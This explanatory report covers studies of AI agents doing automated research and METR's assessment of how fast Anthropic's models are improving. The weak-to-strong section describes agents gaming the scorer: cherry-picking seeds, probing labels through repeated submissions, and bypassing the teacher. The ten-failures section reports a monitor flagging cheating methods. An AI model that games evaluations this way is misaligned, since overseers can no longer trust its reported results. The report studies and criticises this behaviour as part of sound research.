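*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

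The human baseline is rather weak. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The gap in cost is smaller than the gap in hours, since at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its later study, those 112 hours would cost $16,800.

People also chose the measure, the models and the data, and supplied working code for the earlier methods. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human PGR. Agents did worse with more detailed guidance, both when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps and when they started from specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, many of which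 sounded principled but didn't work.

### Transfer and cheating

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, partly by checking whether the untrained student favors the same label. It then corrects the labels before training. Another method trains only on the half of the examples whose labels best fit patterns in the student's internal representations, an idea Wen and colleagues call "alien".

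To see whether the ideas worked elsewhere, the researchers applied the two leading methods to other tasks, changing only their settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the best method's PGR as 0.94 for checking mathematics and 0.47 for checking code, the latter about double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

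Wen and colleagues tried the agents' label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but it gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences were too weak to show which labels were wrong, and the researchers suspect that they elicited those preferences badly. Anthropic's summary calls label correction the agents' most effective method, but the full report gives it a PGR of 0.78, so this result is little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

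The 0.97 may be somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the mathematics task, an agent ignored the teacher and used majority voting, which bypassed the problem the agents were supposed to solve. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

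### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended this approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document
- power seeking
- deception
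- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, spent about 30 minutes training a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, received a score and tried again. They couldn't train the model on the outputs of a stronger one, so most methods used the model's own answers.

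On each benchmark, training closes some share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, and that share is the score. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark. For example, scores of 90%, 90% and 0% have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

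Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. All ten also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Most of the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times larger and in Petri, an automated audit in which one model holds adversarial conversations with another. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because agents that optimised only one didn't find a method that generalised.

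The methods were also supposed to leave general ability intact, but the tests were so small that a method failed only if it lowered a score by more than about 11 to 13 points. This was a lenient check. All ten reported methods lowered instruction-following scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, a loss that would make a company hesitate to release the model.

The agents chose their own hypotheses, but mostly chose published ones. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a known technique. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the agents' initial literature review, the share of the sycophancy gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this compares only one run of each kind. But when a judge rejected proposals that weren't novel enough, the winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking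 scored higher for novelty than the human researchers' ideas. In the Petri audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent retrained the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 were among the reported methods, but Opus 4.8 did both the research and the monitoring, so it may have missed some.

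### Thirty ideas from human researchers

For comparison, Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each of whom had at least a year of experience in AI safety and had a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

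Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted a proposal and never saw its score, while the agents revised theirs after every score. The agents' result is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. This counts less against the human ideas than it seems to, because a single benchmark without improvement brings the whole score to zero, and a researcher who can't run the experiment can't notice this. Comparing the human ideas with the agents' first proposals would have been more informative, as would giving people the same scoring tool.

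Anthropic's headline figures make the agents' advantage over human researchers look larger than it was. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, but the 85% is for the agents' best methods, while the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best human proposal closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap.

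Chen, Wen and Kirchner then started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were about the same, which suggests that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. In the weak-to-strong study, however, even vague directions helped a great deal. One possible reason for the difference is that the ten failures already have a large literature, which all the agents read before they began, so even those that chose their own direction had some human guidance.

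### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In these experiments, as in most of the work on automated training, the agent improved a much smaller model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, training on its best dataset of about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap in the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

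This is the closest any of the four studies comes to a model aligning its successor. But Sonnet 5 chose its data using the same audit that produced the final score, whereas in the main experiments Petri served as an independent test. The early version had also received some alignment training beforehand. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive the further reinforcement learning on other tasks that a model in development normally goes through.

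### The AI Scientist and its workshop paper

A benchmark can show that a method reduces deception, but it can't show that a finding is worth publishing. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe The AI Scientist, a system that produces whole papers in four phases:

1. It collects ideas within a field that the user specifies and discards any that closely resemble published work.
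2. It writes and runs the experiments. In the more independent version, it keeps a branching tree of programs and extends the most promising ones.
3. It writes the paper from its notes and searches for literature to cite.
4. An automated reviewer grades the result.

With the organisers' consent, the researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew the top-scoring paper, as planned from the start, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise.

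The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance, about two would be accepted on average, and the chance of at least one acceptance would be 97%. The actual result, one acceptance, is slightly below that average, though three papers are too few to conclude much. The main conference accepted only 32% of submissions, and the team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for it.

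People also decided which papers to submit, and knowing which results to drop is part of a researcher's job. They filtered the system's output at each stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop, the code implemented it correctly and the formatting was right. Lu and colleagues argue that this only saved money, since the system would have written the same three papers without any filtering, along with others. They're right about the papers, but the success rate would presumably have been lower if the team had submitted everything.

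### How good is the automated reviewer?

The automated reviewer could in principle take over this job. It writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with the conference's, and they separated papers that its underlying model might have seen in training from newer ones. The human figures come from an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. Balanced accuracy is the average of a reviewer's success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so random guessing scores about 50%.

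| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the automated reviewer performs about as well as people. It does on average, but people reject about half the papers that the other committee would accept, while the automated reviewer accepts about half of those that the conference rejected. This is a problem when filtering mass-produced papers. If 10 out of 100 generated papers deserved acceptance, the reviewer would accept about 8 of them, along with 47 of the other 90.

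Lu and colleagues also used the reviewer to show that papers improve with newer models and with more computing time. The trend is plausible, but it depends on the same reviewer, which is lenient.

### Unpublished questions, graded by their authors

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a stricter test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main research question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but weren't yet public, so it couldn't look up the answer. The original authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

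One question was whether a language model's personality consists of separate traits that researchers can measure, and adjust by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a deployed model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate, before the right answers are known. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in API credits and a separate GPU budget.

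The agents needed very little help. The team fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable rewrite. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the team's collaborators, most of whom had predicted the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

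Neither paper made real progress on its question. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 ("reject") and the alarm paper got a 1 ("strong reject"). The reviewers did find a few points of interest, such as the personality agent's finding that training a model on only the style of harmful answers didn't make it misbehave more broadly.

### Where the agents went wrong

Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, close to the ones the original studies started with, but abandoned them too quickly and on poor evidence. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and it tested traits it seemed to have picked by hand. The other agent tried six approaches to the alarm in its first 14 hours, nearly all on data with artificial changes. When they failed, it wrote a paper claiming that a model's internal workings offered no advantage for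 this purpose. Viet Nguyen, who led the original study, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failures can't show that every approach would fail.

The alarm paper did include a method that did not use the model's internals and beat two existing detectors on artificial data. On real data, its score for distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

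Criticism didn't help the agents much. Each could consult an internal reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and three outside AI reviewing tools. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the internal reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to favourable reviews from the most lenient outside tool. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half their API credits unspent. They also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to automatic rejection.

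The reviewer apparently recognised problems that the writer couldn't solve, which looks like a generation–verification gap. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such a reviewer could provide a reward for training better research agents. But they concede that both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate. The AI Scientist's reviewer judged both good and bad papers, and it accepted about half of the bad ones.

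To check whether the agent software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software. This agent had the opposite problem with money, spending its $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. Unlike the Claude agents, it found a real dataset, but its experiments were also too small and it contributed nothing new. Like them, it reported a negative result honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in any of these runs, perhaps because there was no score to manipulate.

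### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Question | Budget | Human baseline | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | How can a strong model learn from a weak teacher? | 800 agent-hours, $18,000 | Two researchers for seven days | PGR | 0.97, against 0.23 for people |
| Chen, Wen and Kirchner | Which training reduces each of ten failures? | Five agents for up to 48 hours per failure | 30 ideas, up to eight hours per researcher | Benchmarks | Agents ahead on all seven failures compared |
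| Lu and colleagues | Chosen by the system within a workshop's theme | Up to an hour per experiment | Other submissions, 70% accepted | Blind reviewers | One of three papers above the threshold |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two questions from unpublished papers | Six days and $3,000 per question, plus GPUs | The usual standard for NeurIPS papers | The original authors | Both papers rejected |

Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in both the second and fourth rows, so the model's general ability can't explain why the agents did well on the ten failures and badly on the two papers. The agents working on failures received a trustworthy score after each half-hour of training, so they lost little time on a poor hypothesis. The agents writing papers had to decide for themselves whether an experiment was a fair test, and they failed at this.

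In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues make a related distinction between verifying a result and choosing what is worth evaluating. In the study of ten failures, people did most of the choosing. They picked the failures, chose benchmarks for each, and read about 25 questions and 25 model responses before accepting a benchmark.

Wen and colleagues doubt that this kind of judgement, which researchers often call taste, is essential. If an agent can try hundreds of ideas cheaply, variety may be enough. Their results support this where a good score exists, but the argument is harder to apply to the rejected papers. The two Claude agents may have stopped too early, but the software around GPT-5.6 Sol kept restarting it with new criticism until the budget ran out, and the result was no better.

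The verdicts also depend on the choice of problem and judge. Anthropic says it chose a weak-to-strong problem that was unusually well suited to automation. Blind reviewers are impartial but inconsistent, and Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which another committee would have rejected about half the papers accepted at NeurIPS. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. The graders in the shadow evaluation knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Several leading members of the team also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Bias could have lowered the papers' scores by a point or so, but it doesn't explain the page limit, the tiny experiments or the unanimous rejections from the agents' own reviewer.

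A more serious gap in the shadow evaluation is that no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days. The original researchers took months and used far more computing time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unused and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not their number. That convincingly explains why these papers failed, but it doesn't show how a capable researcher new to the topic would have done in a week.

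The two studies of paper-writing disagree less than they appear to, because they applied different standards. The AI Scientist's successful paper met the standard of a workshop that accepted most submissions, and the system's developers agreed that the paper wasn't good enough for the main conference. Kirgis and colleagues applied the higher, main-conference standard. They also mention a paper by another system, Zochi. Its developer reports that a main conference accepted the paper in 2025, but people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers.

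These samples are all small: one weak-to-strong problem, ten failures, three workshop papers and two shadow evaluations. The ten failures are the best evidence, since the agents made progress on every one. The evidence against agents as independent researchers comes from only two questions, and a second model was tried on just one of them. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of the work at frontier laboratories is open-ended research and how much is steady improvement of a known score. If most of it is steady improvement, agents with poor research judgement could still speed it up considerably.

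## AI's share of model development inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published claims about the share of their research that AI was doing. In November, an outside group that had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data reported on how fast the company's models were improving.

These publications cover three quantities: how much of the work AI does, how fast models improve, and how much AI can do without people. These quantities don't have to rise together. A company could hand nearly all its coding to AI and hardly speed up, if its researchers mostly wait for training runs to finish. It could also double its speed with AI that only assists people.

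### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's index rates research and development tasks by how large a part Claude plays in them. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. A lower level covers tasks on which Claude collaborates with a researcher. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of tasks in August, according to *2027*, by the Substack writer therandomarchivist. On roughly two-thirds of the tasks, then, Claude worked with a researcher but didn't lead.

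None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model learns arithmetic better from 64 rollouts per problem than from eight. Claude could write the code, start both runs, fix whatever breaks and plot the results, and this would probably count as Claude leading the work. But the researcher chose the question and still has to decide whether to change the next model based on the results.

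Claude need not have become 26 times as useful for the figure to rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, because "leads" is a threshold. If Claude was already close to that threshold on many tasks in February, a modest improvement would have been enough to meet it on all of them at once.

Any such share also depends on what counts as a task. Twenty quick experiments may count for more than a single decision about a model's architecture, even if the decision matters more. AI makes small experiments easier to run, so researchers run more of them, which can raise AI's share even if people do as much work as before. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and a model that overrated its own contribution would inflate the index, much as a model that grades its own answers can inflate its reward.

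### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced in September that it had developed an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is about what the system can do, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%.

Help Net Security, a trade news site, reported that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This figure excludes any tasks that failed despite help. The phrase "a few days" also makes the agents sound more independent than they are, because a longer task gives them more chances to need help.

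therandomarchivist also reports that OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 workdays in August for every workday of a human researcher. That figure measures running time, though, and an agent that spends a day on a hopeless approach adds as much to it as one that finds an improvement.

The definition fits the results of outside experiments, in which agents do well when someone else has defined the task and the test of success, and much worse when they have to decide what is worth testing. OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028.

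### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

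Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on its training compute, staff numbers, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. METR worked only from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so that models that score near the maximum on easy tests can still be compared with older ones. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

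METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence other than benchmarks. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. These models make a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible. With only the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once when Claude Mythos appeared and then continued at its old rate, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The unreleased models also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model,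 according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### How firm is the 1.9?

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

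The assumption matters so much because benchmark scores have no natural unit. Suppose three successive models solve 50%, 70%, and 90% of the tasks on a test. If the tasks get harder at a steady rate, the two steps are equally large. If the last fifth of the tasks are much harder than the rest, the second step is larger, and the same scores show progress accelerating.

METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Understated scores would mean that part of the acceleration isn't real. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow stretch before October 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast.

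All of these estimates are above 1, so some acceleration is likely. But 1.1 would be barely any acceleration, and none of the figures covers work that is hard to grade. METR is unsure how far progress on well-specified tasks carries over to other work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models solve nearly everything on them, so further progress is harder to measure.

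### Compute, hiring or AI?

Models can improve faster because a company trains them with more compute or because it finds better methods. METR, which had Anthropic's compute figures, says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic does use more compute than before, but that would explain an acceleration only if compute had also grown at a faster rate. If training compute had tripled every year both before and after October 2025, for example, it would have contributed about the same amount to the rate of progress in both periods.

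The remaining explanation is better research, which doesn't have to come from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

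In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez of the podcast publisher 80,000 Hours summarises part of the argument that AI is the main cause of the acceleration. She says new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted.

This argument isn't conclusive, because a single breakthrough can have lasting effects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Anthropic already had reasoning models before October 2025, so their arrival doesn't explain METR's result, but it shows that a change in method can lastingly speed up progress without AI doing the research.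 METR may have had good evidence against another change of this kind, but outsiders can't tell because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

### Twelve times faster at one's desk

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them.

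Even if the answers were accurate, they would be compatible with a company that moves only twice as fast. Suppose that 45% of the time needed to get a research result goes on things that AI can't speed up, such as training runs, and that AI makes the other 55% twelve times as fast. The total time falls from 100 units to

$$45 + \frac{55}{12} \approx 50$$

and results arrive only twice as fast.

When work takes less time, people also change which work they do. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. The extra experiments are presumably less promising on average than those people already considered worth two days, so running twelve times as many experiments won't produce twelve times as many discoveries.

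Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but adds that the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Others have criticised Anthropic for relying on what its staff say. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from the company and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even a smaller claim, a fourfold productivity gain, is very unlikely to be true if taken literally. It would mean that AI was as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI, including meetings and thinking.

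### Whether Anthropic's AI has doubled its speed

METR's result seems to contradict Anthropic's public risk report from August. According to Brinsa, the company wrote there that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The pace matters because Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, according to Rodriguez, it plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development.

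The two figures measure different things. Anthropic's statement concerns the speed-up that AI causes, while METR's 1.9 is the whole acceleration, whatever the cause. If the new rate is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, then AI alone would have raised the rate to

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$$

times its earlier level. That is less than 2, so Anthropic and METR could both be right. METR's figure also includes models that finished training after the August report.

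| Figure | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Rate of improvement since October 2025, compared with before | METR's main analysis |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same rate under other assumptions | METR's alternative analyses |
| 1.4 | The same comparison with all developers' models included | METR |
| 1.97 | Acceleration implied by one leading indicator | METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August report |
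| About 1.7 | Acceleration without the newest internal models | Anthropic, with Haiku 5.5 |
| At least 1.5 | Speed-up estimated in September | Anthropic, with Opus 5.5 |
| About 12 | Employees' own productivity, as they judged it | Slack polls at Anthropic |

However, the uncertainty is much larger than the gap between 1.72 and 2, so nobody can say with confidence which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. With the same 80% share, an overall acceleration of 1.3 would mean that AI had raised the rate to 1.24 times its old level, while an overall acceleration of 3 would mean 2.6 times.

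Anthropic's public wording also sounded more certain than its private analysis. The private version of the August report, which Brinsa describes, had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

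Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, went further. She said that, based on the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable if one treats the threshold as a precaution. Measurements of the speedup are so imprecise that a company that waits until it is sure it has doubled its speed will probably prepare its safeguards late.

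### What AI didn't do on its own

The acceleration METR measured came mainly from AI helping people. METR found that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant, fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* also reports. Researchers did describe "signs of life", early hints that AI might soon make such contributions.

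This is consistent with the 26% in Anthropic's index, because a task that Claude leads still has a supervisor, and the tasks it leads may not be the most important ones. METR's public report doesn't give figures for individual stages of training, so it doesn't show, for example, whether Claude contributes more to pretraining or to reinforcement learning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted the finding. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

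The policy research organisation RAND reached a similar conclusion about the whole industry in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Several laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code, but according to the paper, no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

Elon Musk has been vaguer about his company xAI. He said in March that each Grok model "is built by the one before it", with people gradually less involved, but added that the process wasn't yet fully automated. Such claims are easy to make because companies define "recursive self-improvement" differently. Some use it for any contribution AI makes to improving models, which has been happening for years, while others reserve it for AI that improves models entirely on its own.

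### Will the gains compound?

A laboratory that works twice as fast as before will get to the next model sooner, but it will keep accelerating only if each better model speeds up research by more than the last one did.

Suppose that research now moves at twice its old pace, and that every further two years' worth of old-style progress doubles the pace again. The first two years' worth takes one year, the next takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on:

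$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \dots = 2 \text{ years}$$

Suppose the first stage of AI development takes a year and research speed doubles with each stage. If every stage needs the same amount of research, progress in theory becomes unlimited within two years. But if each stage needs twice as much research as the one before, every stage takes a year and the pace never changes. People disagree mostly about whether the help from AI or the difficulty of the remaining problems grows faster.

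METR's main result is consistent with either view. It compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate afterwards, and a rate that increases once could then stay constant for years. The rise in published estimates, from at least 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9, also doesn't show that the speed-up is growing, because the first figure was only a lower limit and the last increase came from adding newer models to the data.

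METR sees a significant risk that AI development will accelerate further. It found no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. Anthropic redacted the details. McCandlish reports METR's view that development could "by default" accelerate further, and says Anthropic began working with METR because the company expected progress to keep accelerating.

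Several forecasts go further than this evidence. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

Such an extrapolation depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August reaches 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches about 92%. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last tasks to be automated are the hardest, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

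therandomarchivist describes TasteVal, a benchmark of research judgement. Performance had recently doubled about every three months on a measure based on experimental compute, but every 14.6 months on a stricter measure, the quality of the final result for a fixed budget. The slower rate seems more relevant to compounding, because a laboratory's budget for experiments is limited and better judgement would have to make up for that.

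According to the same writer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark moved his estimate for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027 after seeing new results of this kind. The six researchers of the AI Futures Project also now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They changed their forecast mainly because of METR's assessment, so the forecast and METR's report aren't independent evidence.

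The laboratories' forecasts vary. Musk said full automation might come by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027, while OpenAI is targeting March 2028 for an automated researcher. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reportedly told investors in October that AI was already speeding up training and releases and that he expected further acceleration over the following year. Laboratory leaders know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also have products and shares to sell. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report appeared.

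John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the Los Angeles Times that researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, and that experiments in which models train other models have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. This history is good reason to doubt that any use of AI in research must lead to an explosion. It is less helpful for judging a rate that has recently changed, and some sceptics had already guessed too low. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

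On present evidence, a one-time rise in the rate of progress explains METR's figures about as well as compounding does. Results from a few more models would help distinguish the two. If the gains are compounding, scores should rise above the new, steeper trend line. If scores stay on that line or fall below it, harder problems are offsetting the extra research.

### What outsiders can't check

Much of this dispute depends on data that only the companies have. According to Sarma and colleagues, neither frontier laboratories nor leading hardware vendors systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much compute they give to experiments directed by AI, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from ideas that AI generated. Anthropic's index addresses the first for a single company. Data on the third would be especially useful, because it would help to distinguish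 AI that only writes code quickly from AI that can tell researchers what to try.

METR's access did much to fill these gaps, but little of what it learned is public. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. It says that Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that even the researchers who saw this evidence were very unsure how to fit it together. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would need this evidence to judge whether the gains will compound. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

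McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason is plausible, since any competitor would value a list of the most productive uses of AI in research. It applies less obviously to overall measures, such as the share of improvements that came from AI's ideas, because a competitor would learn little from them about how to get the same result. McCandlish says Anthropic will publish its own analysis of its speed, including where the company stands relative to its policy.

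Anthropic also narrowed METR's assessment midway, dropping a planned check of how the company divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. The automated alignment studies suggest that agents can speed up safety research too, but only if they get the compute to run it, so the check would have been relevant to whether that research is keeping up.

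METR has reason to be careful with companies because, as it acknowledges, criticising redactions could affect its future access. One team member had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

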